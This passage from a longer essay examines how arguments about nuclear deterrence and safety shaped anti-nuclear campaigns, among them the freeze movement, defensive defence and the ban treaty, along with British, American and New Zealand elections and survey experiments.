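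About 300,000 West German infantry, in 450 battalions, would form a web covering the country. Each small team would defend a patch of ground it knew well, moving between several fortified positions and using mines, mortars and automatic anti-tank weapons. Sensors and minefields would cover the border, and the teams would be closer together deeper inside the country. A mobile force of about 200,000, called the spider, would counter-attack within the web. It would include armoured units from West Germany and its allies.

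The plan was meant to defeat a blitzkrieg, an offensive that relies on mass and speed. The web would slow the invaders and make it hard for them to advance in small groups. They would have to crowd together, and the mobile force could then block them or cut them off. Decoys would fill their sensors with false signals. The mobile force would depend on supply depots and underground communications in the web, so it could not fight far beyond the border. A Soviet general could therefore see that it was unfit for an invasion. The infantry would be spread thinly, so a surprise attack would have few targets worth hitting.

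Conetta and Knight (1990), in *After Conventional Cuts*, thought this would make a crisis less dangerous. NATO's existing plans required heavy units to move 50 kilometres or more east when tension rose, and the other side might mistake that for the start of an attack. If NATO's leaders held the units back to avoid alarming the other side, they risked being unready.

Grin and Unterseher expected West Germany to need 800,000 troops in wartime, about 200,000 fewer than in existing plans, partly because they would use reservists more intensively. They did not estimate the cost of the fortifications and equipment. In Britain, scrapping the bomb would not have paid for a much larger army. The government estimated in 1982 that Trident would cost £7.5 billion over more than a decade, when it was spending about £14 billion a year on defence. Anyone who wanted to replace the bomb with conventional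 forces had to consider asking for higher taxes or more soldiers, which the 1957 White Paper had promised to spare people.

Military critics said a purely defensive force would leave the initiative to the enemy and could not cope with a very large offensive. Grin and Unterseher replied that a defender can control a battle without moving much, by making the attacker fight on prepared ground. They accepted that NATO could not counter-attack into Warsaw Pact territory, but thought such an attack would risk nuclear retaliation anyway.

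A more serious difficulty is that infantry cannot stop a missile, so an enemy that was unable to conquer West Germany could still threaten to destroy Hamburg. The web offered protection against invasion, but to deal with nuclear blackmail West Germans would have had to keep the American nuclear umbrella or decide that such threats were seldom credible. When a member of the House of Lords asked about the Alternative Defence Commission's proposals in April 1983, the government answered that a nuclear element would remain essential to NATO "in order to deter aggression and prevent war" (Hansard, 1983).

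The plan also required West Germans to prepare for a war fought across their own country. In the surveys of the late 1970s, that prospect had made some of them less willing to support armed resistance. According to Conetta and Knight, defensive defence was still not on NATO's public agenda in 1990. The Warsaw Pact dissolved the following year. Unterseher (2024) has since proposed defensive defence as a way to protect Ukraine.

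### The freeze: keep the deterrent, stop the race

Randall Forsberg took almost the opposite approach. Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* recounts that in 1979 she spoke to American peace activists who wanted the United States alone to stop producing and deploying nuclear weapons. She told them that if they asked both superpowers to stop, "the great majority of the American people would completely agree with you". In her "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race", which she began drafting that December, she emphasised that a freeze would preserve the existing nuclear balance.

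Under the freeze proposal, as the National Academies' *The Nuclear Freeze* describes it, both countries would stop making plutonium and enriched uranium for weapons, testing nuclear explosives and assembling warheads. They would also stop testing, producing and deploying missiles for nuclear warheads and new or additional aircraft meant mainly to carry nuclear weapons.

Under the freeze, the United States and the Soviet Union could still maintain the weapons they had. They could repair worn-out missiles and aircraft or replace them with others of the same type, and they could replace an old submarine with a new one if it carried existing missiles. Thermonuclear weapons need fresh tritium, a form of hydrogen with a half-life of about 12 years, so the freeze could allow enough reactor capacity to supply it. Aircraft and cruise missiles that could carry either nuclear or conventional explosives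 were harder to deal with. Forsberg's supporters suggested allowing only conventional versions, replacing old ones one for one, or leaving the aircraft and missiles out of the freeze and controlling only their warheads.

Supporters of the freeze argued that it would make deterrence more stable. The United States was developing the MX, Trident II and Pershing II, missiles accurate enough to threaten Soviet weapons and command posts, and the Soviet Union would probably try to match them. Each side would then have more reason to launch its missiles on warning of an attack, before they were destroyed. A freeze would prevent this. Its ban on missile tests would also gradually reduce each side's confidence that it could carry out a precisely timed first strike, but would have less effect on retaliation against cities, which needs much less precision.

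Each country would check compliance first with its own satellites and electronic monitoring, and then through exchanges of information and on-site inspections. International inspectors already had methods for detecting whether anyone was diverting material from civilian reactors. Supporters thought a complete halt would be easier to police than a set of limits, because any new missile leaving a factory would be evidence of cheating and nobody would have to argue about quotas. A government could hide some production, but each side already had 20,000 to 30,000 warheads, so a few more would make little difference.

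The conservative Heritage Foundation's *The Hard Facts the Nuclear Freeze Ignores* (1982), published the day after several states voted for the freeze, disputed nearly all of this. It denied that the two arsenals were in balance. The United States had about 9,000 warheads to the Soviet Union's 7,500, but Soviet missiles could carry almost four times the weight, so the paper argued that a freeze would make an American disadvantage permanent. It also rejected the popular claim that both sides had far more weapons than they needed. The United States expected to absorb a first strike, which could destroy most of its land-based missiles and bombers and almost half its missile submarines, so it had to have many more weapons than it would need to retaliate.

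Heritage also doubted that anyone could verify a freeze. A satellite can photograph a missile silo but cannot show how many warheads the missile carries or whether engineers have improved its guidance. Heritage thought the Soviet Union would have no reason to agree to later reductions if a freeze had already protected its advantage. The Soviets had agreed to talks on missiles in Europe only after NATO decided to deploy its own.

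Other critics pointed out that the freeze left air defences and anti-submarine weapons unrestricted. If Soviet forces got better at shooting down bombers and finding submarines while American bombers and submarines stayed the same, the American deterrent would weaken. The House of Representatives added these systems to its version of the freeze in 1983, which met the objection but made the agreement harder to verify and negotiate. The defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, warned that a freeze might tempt the Soviet Union into nuclear blackmail.

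Heritage's comparison of missile sizes was its weakest argument, because even after the losses it described, the surviving American submarines could have destroyed the major Soviet cities. An advantage in missile size matters to deterrence only if a leader believes it would limit that damage or make the other side give way. Later events partly supported both sides. In the 1987 treaty that abolished both superpowers' intermediate-range land-based missiles, the Soviet Union accepted the kind of on-site inspection Heritage had thought unlikely. But it did so after NATO had begun deploying its missiles, as one would expect from Heritage's account of Soviet bargaining.

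In October 1982 Andrew Kohut, the president of Gallup, told The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Freeze Issue* (1982) that close to 70 per cent of Americans supported a verifiable freeze by both sides, but 61 per cent would oppose one that left the Soviet Union ahead, and 60 per cent did not trust the Soviets to keep to the agreement. The California campaign responded to these fears in its television advertisements. In one, the actor Judd Hirsch promised "No trusting; no guesswork", and said there would be no deal without a way to check on the Russians.

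A general call for a freeze was easy to support, even in Congress, where some members voted for both the freeze and the MX missile. In December 1983 the campaign decided to ask Congress to suspend funding for testing and deploying new missiles if the Soviet Union halted the same activities. Members could no longer support both the freeze and the MX, and fewer of them supported the freeze, according to the National Academies chapter.

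### The bishops' conditions

A moral objection doesn't depend on whether deterrence works, since a policy may be effective and still be wrong. The American Catholic bishops had been moving towards this position for years. Heritage quotes a 1976 statement in which they said it was wrong even to threaten to attack civilian populations as part of a strategy of deterrence. In 1979 Cardinal John Krol, speaking for the bishops, told a Senate committee that it was wrong both to use strategic nuclear weapons and to declare an intention to use them.

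Taken literally, this would have required the United States to abandon deterrence whatever the Soviet Union did. The bishops' 1983 pastoral letter, *The Challenge of Peace*, did not go that far. They say in an extract in *The Nuclear Freeze Movement*, from the publisher Macmillan, that good ends such as defending one's country cannot justify weapons that "kill indiscriminately and threaten whole societies". They supported an immediate, verifiable halt to new nuclear weapons on both sides, followed by deep cuts. Elsewhere in the letter they condemned deliberate attacks on cities, even in retaliation, and could see no circumstances that would justify using nuclear weapons first.

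Yet they gave deterrence itself a "strictly conditioned moral acceptance", following Pope John Paul II, who had said in 1982 that it could be acceptable as a step towards disarmament. They insisted that the weapons exist only to prevent others from using theirs, which ruled out plans to fight and win a nuclear war. They also said the United States should seek only enough weapons for that purpose, not superiority, and should judge every new weapon by whether it made disarmament more or less likely. Cardinal Terence Cooke of New York had similarly called deterrence "morally tolerable" in 1981, as long as the country was sincerely looking for something better.

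These conditions were awkward for the bishops, because a government that promised never to retaliate would deter nobody. They avoided this problem by not saying whether every conceivable retaliation against a military target would be wrong. Their rejection of first use was harder to reconcile with existing policy, because NATO reserved the right to use nuclear weapons first if it was losing a conventional war in Europe. A Catholic who followed the letter could support deterrence of a nuclear attack on America, but not the full guarantee to West Germany.

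Heritage replied that the clergy had ignored the most important question, which was how best to prevent a war. It also thought they were condemning an outdated strategy, since the United States was aiming more of its weapons at military targets and fewer at cities. But Lord Zuckerman, a former chief scientific adviser to the British government whom Thompson quotes, expected even an attack on military installations to kill millions or tens of millions of civilians.

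Some clergy were willing to accept the danger of disarming. Heritage reports that when someone asked Archbishop Raymond Hunthausen of Seattle about the danger of the whole world becoming a slave labour camp, he said we should trust in God. That may be a complete answer for a believer, but Heritage asked whether national leaders could make policy on that basis, and many frightened voters presumably wondered too.

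### Schools, hospitals and jobs

Campaigners could also object to the cost of nuclear weapons without disputing that they kept people safe. New Jersey's ballot measure of November 1982 called for a mutual freeze and for the savings to be used for "human needs and tax reduction". Michigan's proposed moving the money to civilian use. The arms programmes were expensive enough to make this attractive. In his pamphlet, Thompson quotes estimates of up to $100 billion for 200 MX missiles and their bases, or $500 million for each missile. He also complains that British governments had spent £1 billion on new warheads for Polaris without telling Parliament, or even the full Cabinet, so that nobody outside a small group could weigh the cost.

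The argument has stayed much the same. The Arms Control Association's *Call to Halt and Reverse the Nuclear Arms Race* (2025) calls for a mutual, verifiable halt by the nuclear-armed states and for the savings to go to human needs, including help for people and places harmed by nuclear testing. In Britain, the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament's *Alternative Defence Review* (2025) has chapters on waste, on what it calls the growth and jobs myths, and on moving arms workers into other industries. The review grew out of the RMT transport union's decision to work with peace groups, and its supporters want the money spent on health, education and secure, unionised jobs, as *Alternative Defence Review calls to invest in welfare not warfare* explains.

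Campaigners needed a separate answer on jobs, because a promise of more hospitals would not reassure a welder in Barrow. According to Statewatch's *No-nuclear defence study* (1991), the Alternative Defence Commission and peace researchers at Bradford University argued in 1984 that non-nuclear defence could release skills and resources for the rest of the economy. That may well be true of an economy over ten years, but a shipyard worker would still have been exchanging an existing wage for a promised one.

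Defenders of deterrence had a good reply to the argument that the money could be better spent. Dulles had promoted nuclear weapons as cheap security, and if Britain replaced them with larger conventional forces, it could not spend the same money on schools. A freeze would save only the cost of new weapons, since governments would still have to maintain the old ones. The spending argument also depends on voters doubting that the weapons protect them. Someone who believes that the bomb prevents invasion will regard its cost as an insurance premium, and is unlikely to give up the protection to fund something else.

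### What the weapons do to people

Campaigners for the ban treaty tried to move governments' debate away from national security and towards the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons. *Seismic Impact* (Reed, 2024) describes this shift as deliberate and says the same approach had already helped to produce treaties against landmines and cluster munitions. At conferences in Norway, Mexico and Austria in 2013 and 2014, doctors, scientists and survivors described what a nuclear explosion does to a city. The Red Cross warned that no relief organisation could cope with the aftermath.

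Thompson had used the same material in 1980. He intended to summarise the medical reports from Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but he felt sick whenever he sat down to write, so he quoted children's accounts instead. One was by Fujio Tsujimoto, who was five when the bomb fell on Nagasaki. He reached the school air-raid shelter with his grandmother, but his mother, brother and younger sisters died, and he watched the survivors cremate his mother in the playground. Years later, as a pupil at the same school, he could still dig up charcoal there.

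Such testimony corrects the idea that nuclear war would at least be quick. Fallout, or famine caused by smoke blocking the sun, could also kill people in countries that no nuclear arsenal protects, which raises a question of fairness. Their governments had good reason to want a say. The treaty they negotiated prohibits having, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons, so a country that joins must give up nuclear deterrence, including protection by an ally's nuclear weapons.

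The United States, Britain and France rejected the treaty on the day it was adopted in July 2017. In a joint statement, they said it disregarded the realities of international security and was incompatible with deterrence, which they credited with keeping the peace in Europe and North Asia for more than 70 years. They added that the treaty offered no solution to North Korea's nuclear programme.

They could have gone further and accepted everything the survivors said. Deterrence works by making the consequences of an attack unbearable, so evidence that the threat could fail counts against it, but evidence of how terrible those consequences would be does not. The treaty's members seem to have recognised this. At their second meeting they returned to the question of safety, asking governments, scientists and campaigners to challenge deterrence by comparing the risks it creates with the assumptions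 it rests on.

### What a frightened voter had to give up

A voter in the early 1980s (or a later decade, for the ban treaty) who feared both nuclear war and an armed enemy would have had to make very different sacrifices depending on which of the six answers they accepted.

| Campaigners' answer | What the voter would give up | What would still protect the voter |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the targets | The British bomb and American nuclear bases, whatever Moscow did | Conventional forces, and being a less urgent target |
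| Defend without the bomb | The threat of nuclear retaliation, and probably money or time in the reserves | An army built to resist invasion |
| Freeze both arsenals | New weapons, and any chance of getting ahead | The existing deterrent |
| Accept the bishops' conditions | First use, attacks on cities and superiority | A deterrent against nuclear attack, for the time being |
| Spend the money elsewhere | Whatever weapons the savings came from | Whatever weapons were left |
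| Join the ban treaty | All nuclear weapons, nuclear threats and nuclear guarantees | Conventional forces and international law |

The freeze was the most modest of the campaigners' proposals. The United States would not have had to do anything until the Soviet Union agreed to do the same, so a voter could support it without first deciding whether to trust Moscow. But it would have improved safety only to a limited extent. If both governments had accepted it at once, people would still have been threatened by tens of thousands of warheads, and Petrov would still have been watching for missiles in 1983.

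Most of the countries that joined the ban treaty had neither a bomb nor a nuclear ally, so their people also gave up very little. Under the treaty, voters in Britain or West Germany would have given up at least as much as they would have under unilateral disarmament.

Campaigners who used several of these answers at once could contradict themselves. They could not spend the same savings on both infantry and hospitals. A church also could not easily tell its members that threatening cities was a sin and then reassure them that the threat would continue under a freeze. Heritage exploited this by arguing that the clergy's moral case required unilateral disarmament, although Forsberg had designed the freeze so that nobody had to support disarming unilaterally.

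## When did the promise of safety defeat anti-nuclear campaigns?

If belief in nuclear protection defeated anti-nuclear campaigns, campaigners should have done worst where they asked voters to give up the most protection. The elections and referendums of the 1980s offer a rough test. British voters twice rejected a party that promised a non-nuclear defence policy. Most Americans who voted on a nuclear freeze supported it, and New Zealanders kept a ban on nuclear-armed ships after they had lost American protection because of it. Each result has other possible explanations, since few people vote on defence alone.

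### Britain in 1983

Labour, the main opposition party, went into the June 1983 election promising to cancel Trident, refuse the American cruise missiles and close nuclear bases. It was much vaguer about Polaris, the missiles Britain already had. Michael Foot, the party's leader and a founder of CND, said that a vote for Labour was a vote for a Britain without nuclear weapons. His deputy, Denis Healey, said that Polaris would go only if the Russians cut the forces aimed at Britain. A voter could reasonably have concluded that Labour favoured unilateral disarmament, favoured multilateral disarmament, or hadn't decided.

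Labour's share of the vote fell from 36.9 per cent in 1979 to 28.3 per cent in 1983, and the Conservatives won a majority of 144 seats. *British defence policy* (1987), a study of how the parties came to disagree about defence, gives reasons to think that the nuclear issue hurt Labour. In 1979 only 2 per cent of people told Gallup that defence policy had affected their vote, but in one 1983 poll it ranked second only to unemployment. The Conservatives led Labour by 54 points on whether Britain should keep nuclear arms, while their lead on defence in the 1970s had never exceeded 27 points. Of those who considered deserting Labour, 42 per cent gave defence as the main reason.

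Labour also disagreed with most of its own voters. In a 1980 Gallup poll, 61 per cent of them thought giving up nuclear weapons was a bad idea and 26 per cent thought it was a good one.

*The nuclear weapons issue in the 1983 British general election* (1986) concludes that Labour's perceived hostility to nuclear weapons lost the party a considerable number of votes, even after allowing for those it gained. The paper relates voters' opinions on the weapons to how they voted. This partly avoids the problem that people's explanations of their own votes are not very reliable, since someone who has already lost patience with a party may name whatever is in the news. The paper also suggests that Labour might have reduced its losses, or even gained votes, if it had talked more about Britain's lack of control over the American weapons on its soil.

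Even if the effect was "considerable", it is hard to believe that a different policy on Polaris would have closed the gap between Labour and the Conservatives, who finished about 16 points ahead. Labour would have had to win back 8 in every 100 voters directly from the Conservatives, or 16 in every 100 from elsewhere.

CND blames the defeat on the split in the Labour Party. In 1981 several prominent Labour politicians had left to found the Social Democratic Party (SDP), which then formed an alliance with the Liberals. The campaign polls give this explanation some support. *1983 and All That* (Cowling, 2017) compares the first ten polls with the last ten. Labour fell from 34 to 26 per cent and the Alliance rose from 19 to 26, while the Conservatives barely moved. Before the campaign started, changes to constituency boundaries had taken an estimated nine seats from Labour and given the Conservatives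 21.

But the split was partly about defence. Some of the SDP's founders had opposed Labour's move towards unilateral disarmament, and the Alliance offered voters a way to oppose Trident and keep Polaris for the time being. Labour's nuclear policy may therefore have lost it votes to the Alliance. CND also points out that polls showed clear majorities against cruise missiles and Trident. The public therefore didn't endorse everything Margaret Thatcher planned, but a voter could oppose both new systems without wanting to give up the existing Polaris submarines.

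The other familiar explanation is the Falklands War of 1982, in which Britain recaptured the islands from Argentina. The political scientist Norpoth estimates that the war was still worth more than five points to the Conservatives a year later. *Government Popularity and the Falklands War* puts the gain at no more than three points, lasting only three months. It attributes the government's recovery mainly to the economy, and especially to people's growing optimism about their own finances. Clarke, Mishler and Whiteley (1990), in *Recapturing the Falklands*, object that selecting explanatory variables one at a time, as this analysis did, can mislead when several rise and fall together. Using a different method, they found that the war had a strong effect.

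Even if Norpoth is right and the five points would all have gone to Labour, the Conservatives would have stayed about six points ahead. The war may also have made Labour's nuclear policy more damaging to the party, since a government that had just won a war was well placed to tell voters whom to trust on defence. The effects of the war and the nuclear policy probably cannot be fully separated. Belief in deterrence seems to have reduced Labour's vote in 1983, but the party would very likely have lost even without its nuclear policy.

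### Britain in 1987

Labour's policy was clearer at the next election. Its new leader, Neil Kinnock, promised to decommission Polaris, cancel Trident, remove American nuclear weapons from Britain and spend more on conventional forces. The Alternative Defence Commission had recommended a similar policy, and Kinnock soon had to explain how his would work against a nuclear-armed enemy.

On 24 May 1987 Kinnock told David Frost that Britain would use its resources to make any occupation "totally untenable". Two days later, as Wikipedia's *1987 United Kingdom general election* recounts, Thatcher called this a programme for "defeat, surrender, occupation, and finally, prolonged guerrilla fighting". President Reagan called Labour's non-nuclear policies "grievous errors". Kinnock's answer was a serious one in the theory of non-nuclear defence, but it was a terrible election message because it invited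 people to imagine Soviet soldiers in their towns and promised only to make the occupation difficult.

Labour lost again, by about 11 points. *TOO LITTLE TOO LATE* (Anderson, 1987), an article in the left-wing weekly *Tribune*, reported that commentators in the serious newspapers blamed the party's defence policy. Anderson complained that Labour had hardly argued for the policy during the campaign, leaving Healey to make a couple of low-key speeches. If so, the defeat showed the risk of making a frightening promise and then avoiding discussion of it.

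The figures for 1987 do not fit the commentators' explanation very well. At the height of the row, The Press' *Poll tonic for Tories* (1987) reported a poll that put Labour at 32 per cent and the Conservatives at 44. Labour went on to win about 31 per cent, so its support did not collapse as it had in 1983. Its share was also about three points higher than in 1983, when its policy had been less explicit. Fast economic growth, falling unemployment and a still divided opposition all helped the government.

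Labour's leaders nevertheless decided that they could not keep the policy. *Selling or Selling Out Nuclear Disarmament* (2012) describes Kinnock moving from aspiration to accommodation as he neared power. The party dropped unilateral disarmament in 1989. The Conservatives then attacked it for being willing to negotiate Trident away while the Soviet Union kept a large arsenal. Gerald Kaufman, the shadow foreign secretary, replied that British disarmament would depend on an agreement among all the nuclear states to eliminate their arsenals, according to press coverage collected in Julian Lewis' *Labour retreats from unilateralism*. Lewis, later a Conservative MP, had helped to run the Coalition for Peace through Security.

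After abandoning unilateral disarmament, Labour lost again in 1992, with 34 per cent of the vote. The policy was therefore not the only thing keeping the party out of power, although dropping it may have helped a little.

### The freeze wins its votes

In the United States, the freeze campaign did well almost everywhere it got its proposal on a ballot. In November 1980, 59 of the 62 towns that voted on it in western Massachusetts approved it, including many that supported Reagan for president the same day. In March 1982, according to Wittner, 159 of 180 town meetings in Vermont also approved it.

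Nine of the ten states that voted on the freeze later that year approved it. Wisconsin did so in September, and eight of the nine states that voted in November also did, with Arizona the exception. Wittner's count of nine out of ten includes Wisconsin, while Time's count of eight victories covers only the November votes. Santese (2023), in *The SDI*, cites the campaign's own figures, which show about 60 per cent support among some 19 million voters. In California, Reagan's home state, only about 52 per cent voted yes.

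The Reagan administration had worked hard to prevent these results. Robert McFarlane, a White House official, led a group that sent officials around the country to speak against the freeze. In July 1982 Reagan said in California that a freeze would leave the country "desperately vulnerable to nuclear blackmail". That autumn he claimed that foreign agents had helped to instigate the campaign, though the FBI found no evidence that the Soviet Union directed it. The accusation had some effect. In December, 39 per cent of registered voters told Time's pollsters that foreign Communists had "duped" the movement's leaders, and only 32 per cent thought it was a genuine grass-roots campaign, down from 38 per cent in June.

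People could evidently distrust the campaigners and still support a freeze. Wittner reports that five polls in 1983 found an average of 72 per cent in favour of the freeze and 20 per cent against, almost unchanged from 1982. Warnings about blackmail might have been more effective against a proposal to give up the deterrent.

The campaign struggled to turn this support into policy. The state votes were advisory, and only the president could negotiate with Moscow. On 5 August 1982 the House of Representatives rejected a freeze resolution by 204 votes to 202. It passed an amended version in May 1983, but the Republican-majority Senate rejected the idea. Even if both chambers had approved it, they could not have forced Reagan to make a deal he did not want.

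### Reagan's shield

On 23 March 1983, a week after the House had begun debating the new resolution, Reagan proposed a different way to protect people from nuclear attack. Western leaders had told the public since the 1950s that only the threat of retaliation could protect them. Reagan asked Americans to imagine a system that could destroy Soviet missiles before they reached the United States or its allies, and he called on scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The resulting research programme became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which newspapers called Star Wars.

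For a frightened voter, this was in some ways a better offer than the freeze. It promised to remove the danger itself, and Americans could start work on it without waiting for Moscow to agree. It also let the president agree with the protesters that living under the threat of nuclear war was intolerable.

Nobody knew how to build such a shield, and it would have had to work almost perfectly. If the Soviet Union had launched 7,500 warheads and the shield had stopped 90 per cent of them, 750 would still have got through. An imperfect shield could have been more useful after an American first strike, when it would have had fewer Soviet missiles to stop, so Soviet leaders had reason to find it threatening. But the shield did not exist in 1983, so voters did not have to judge how well it worked.

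Santese argues that the speech was partly a response to the freeze movement. A White House working group had decided in 1982 that Reagan should show he shared the public's fear of nuclear war. The speech used much of the movement's language, and it came when Reagan needed votes in Congress for the MX missile. This is reasonable evidence about why the speech was worded and timed as it was, but weaker evidence about where the plan came from. Santese notes that the announcement surprised some of Reagan's advisers, which would be odd if they had planned it together as a campaign tactic.

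The movement argued that SDI would start an arms race in space and violate the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. But its leaders found it hard to mobilise people against a research project that was mostly a budget line and some laboratories, with no missile base for protesters to surround. In 1983 they organised no public events specifically about SDI. Gallup asked its last question about the freeze in September 1984 and afterwards asked about SDI instead.

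Two months later Reagan won re-election with 59 per cent of the vote, against 41 per cent for Walter Mondale, who supported the freeze and won only one state, Minnesota. Some analysts partly credited Reagan's success in reassuring people about war. He had begun saying in April 1982 that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and the following month he had proposed cuts in strategic weapons. But the economy was growing strongly in 1984 after a deep recession, and a president can usually expect to win in those conditions.

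The result did not mean that Americans had turned against the freeze. If voters in 1984 favoured it as much as the public had in 1983, at least 31 per cent of them supported both the freeze and Reagan, even if every Mondale voter also supported the freeze. They apparently wanted the arms race to stop, but not enough to vote against a president they otherwise liked. Reagan's shield may have made that choice easier by suggesting that he was dealing with the problem in his own way. Support that depended on fear was also bound to be less useful to the campaign once people were less afraid. Wittner also points to a rapid fall in media coverage after 1983.

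### The missiles arrive in Europe, and leave

Western European campaigners asked their governments to refuse the cruise and Pershing II missiles that NATO had decided in 1979 to deploy. This demand had more public support than the unilateralists' call for Britain to give up its bomb. In January 1983 about six in ten people in Britain opposed the cruise missiles. Opposition was also strong in the Netherlands and, depending on the question asked, in West Germany.

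Voters still elected governments that intended to accept the missiles. Helmut Kohl's Christian Democrats and their Bavarian allies won almost 49 per cent of the vote in West Germany in March 1983, and Thatcher won in Britain in June. Both elections were largely about the economy. Hundreds of thousands of people demonstrated in several countries that October, but the first missiles reached Britain and West Germany in November. The Dutch government delayed its decision until 1985, and the missiles planned for the Netherlands never arrived. Here the promise of safety had not persuaded most people that they needed the weapons, but governments could deploy them because their supporters cared more about other things.

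In December 1987 Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed a treaty to destroy all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The treaty eliminated the missiles that people had protested against, as well as the Soviet SS-20s. People have argued ever since about who deserves the credit.

Supporters of the deployment say it gave the Soviet Union a reason to bargain. In November 1981 Reagan proposed the "zero option", under which the United States would cancel its missiles if the Soviet Union removed its own. The Soviet Union refused, and its negotiators walked out when the American missiles arrived in 1983. Four years later it accepted much the same deal. On this view, if the campaigners had stopped the deployment, the West would have had nothing to trade and the SS-20s might have stayed.

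Wittner gives the movement much more credit. He quotes Reagan telling his secretary of state in the autumn of 1983 that, if arms control remained an issue, he might propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. Gorbachev met Western peace campaigners frequently, and said in 1988 that his "new thinking" had absorbed the conclusions of antiwar organisations and movements of doctors and scientists. Gorbachev had diplomatic reasons to flatter the Western public, so his statement is not conclusive. But he stopped Soviet nuclear tests without waiting for the United States, which suggests that he thought differently from his predecessors.

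Santese writes that the administration knew the Soviet Union would not accept the zero option, and proposed it to make Reagan look like the peacemaker at a time when European protests worried NATO. The protests therefore probably helped produce the offer that later became the treaty, and the deployment probably helped make it worth accepting. Neither would have been enough without a Soviet leader who wanted an agreement and was prepared to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the Americans would.

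The treaty was a success for the people who had wanted the missiles gone, but it didn't require anyone to decide whether deterrence was worth keeping. Both sides gave up a whole class of weapons, with inspectors to check, and the British and French arsenals stayed as they were.

### New Zealand gives up its guarantee

New Zealand's voters came closest to giving up protection and being happy with the result. The country had no nuclear weapons, but it belonged to ANZUS, a defence pact with Australia and the United States. David Lange's Labour Party won the election of July 1984 promising to keep nuclear-armed and nuclear-powered ships out of New Zealand's ports. The American navy would not say which of its ships carried nuclear weapons, so early in 1985 Lange's government turned away an American destroyer, the USS *Buchanan*. In August 1986 the United States suspended its security obligations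 to New Zealand.

New Zealanders had hoped to keep both the alliance and the ban. In a 1986 poll for the government's Defence Committee of Enquiry, about seven in ten wanted an alliance with larger countries, and about as many wanted their defence to be nuclear-free. When the pollsters asked them to choose between the two, slightly more than half chose the alliance, even if it meant letting the ships in, and more than two-fifths chose the ban.

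Losing the American guarantee did worry people, and Lange might well have lost a referendum on that question in 1986, but he did not hold one. Parliament made the ban law in June 1987, and Labour won re-election two months later with a larger share of the vote, though its free-market economic reforms had a lot to do with that result. The opposition National Party accepted the ban in 1990. By 1991 New Zealand had gone several years without the guarantee and nothing bad had happened, and in a poll that year 54 per cent preferred to let ANZUS lapse rather than admit nuclear ships again.

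New Zealand could try this more safely than West Germany. Its nearest large neighbour, Australia, was about 2,000 kilometres away and remained friendly to New Zealand and allied with the United States. The Soviet Union had no realistic way to invade and little reason to threaten a nuclear attack. The most alarming event of the period was also the work of a Western nuclear power. In July 1985 French agents sank the *Rainbow Warrior*, a Greenpeace ship preparing to protest against French nuclear tests in the Pacific, in Auckland harbour and killed a photographer. After this, it would have been difficult to persuade New Zealanders that Western nuclear weapons kept them safe.

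Distance from an enemy may not be enough for an anti-nuclear campaign to succeed. Australia was almost as remote as New Zealand, and it kept its alliance and its American bases. But it is hard to imagine a British government losing the American guarantee in 1986 and winning an election the next year, as New Zealand's did.

### Testing the argument by experiment

Elections involve so many issues that it is hard to isolate the effect of the argument about safety. Researchers can isolate it in a survey by giving the argument to a random subset of respondents. Herzog, Baron and Gibbons (2022), in *Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty*, did this with 1,219 Americans in August 2019. They asked one group whether the United States should join the ban treaty, and asked four other groups the same question after giving each a reason to oppose it.

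Three of these messages repeated government arguments. The security message was that the United States needed nuclear weapons as protection against other nuclear powers. The other two were that the treaty had weak enforcement and verification, and that it could undermine the older Non-Proliferation Treaty. The last group read that other people opposed the ban.

About 65 per cent of the people who saw none of these messages wanted the United States to join. Daarstad, Park and Balogh (2023) re-ran the analysis in *A Comment on Herzog, Baron, and Gibbons (2022)* and confirmed the main results.

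| Message | Change in support for joining the treaty |
|---|---|
| The treaty is weakly enforced and verified | −19.1 points |
| The country needs nuclear weapons for protection | −17.0 points |
| Other people oppose the treaty | −10.4 points |
| The treaty undermines the Non-Proliferation Treaty | −8.4 points |

The security message therefore reduced support from a clear majority to slightly less than half. The standard error was 4.5 points, so the true effect could plausibly be between about 8 and 26 points, and the experiment cannot establish whether the security message or the enforcement message was more persuasive. The two messages are also related, because a treaty that others can secretly break is mainly a problem for people who think they need protection from those others.

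Daarstad and colleagues found that the security message reduced support for the treaty by 27.6 points among women and 7.5 among men. Women had started out much more favourable, so they had more support to lose. This comparison is less certain than the other results because the original researchers had not planned it.

Although the messages made people less willing to join the treaty, they had little effect on people's opposition to nuclear weapons in general. Many Americans apparently dislike the weapons but would hesitate to give them up if reminded why the country has them. Such reminders would probably sway people less easily in a real campaign. The experiment's participants read one argument with no reply and gave their opinion straight away, whereas voters hear replies and have time to forget. *Atomic Convictions* (Vranka, 2024), which tested arguments about the effects of nuclear weapons,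 also stresses how hard it is to turn changes in belief into support for a policy.

The same team ran a parallel experiment with 1,333 people in Japan, which relies on the American nuclear umbrella and faces a nuclear-armed North Korea (Baron, Gibbons and Herzog, 2020, *Japanese Public Opinion, Political Persuasion, and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*). Among those who saw no message, 75 per cent wanted Japan to join the ban treaty. Support was between 72 and 75 per cent in every other group, including the group that read that the treaty might undermine the American umbrella. None of the differences was statistically significant.

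The obvious explanation is Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Most Japanese people had probably heard the arguments on both sides and made up their minds long before the survey. The survey began on 9 August, the anniversary of the bombing of Nagasaki, which may have strengthened their feelings. But the date can't explain opinions that other polls have recorded for decades. Even so, Japan has not joined the treaty. Its governments have relied on the American guarantee and lived with public disagreement, much as Western European governments did in 1983.

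These surveys took place before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. In *Gender Analysis and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, a reply to Daarstad and colleagues, Herzog, Baron and Gibbons (2023) wondered whether they would still find the same effects. General support for the treaty, at least, seems to have survived. VCDNP's *Global Public Views on Nuclear Deterrence and Nuclear Disarmament* reports that in a survey of 24 countries in the summer of 2023, between 68 and 85 per cent of people in each country supported it. Most people in every country would also have approved of American nuclear retaliation for a nuclear attack on an ally, although the treaty would forbid such retaliation.

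### Which demands survived

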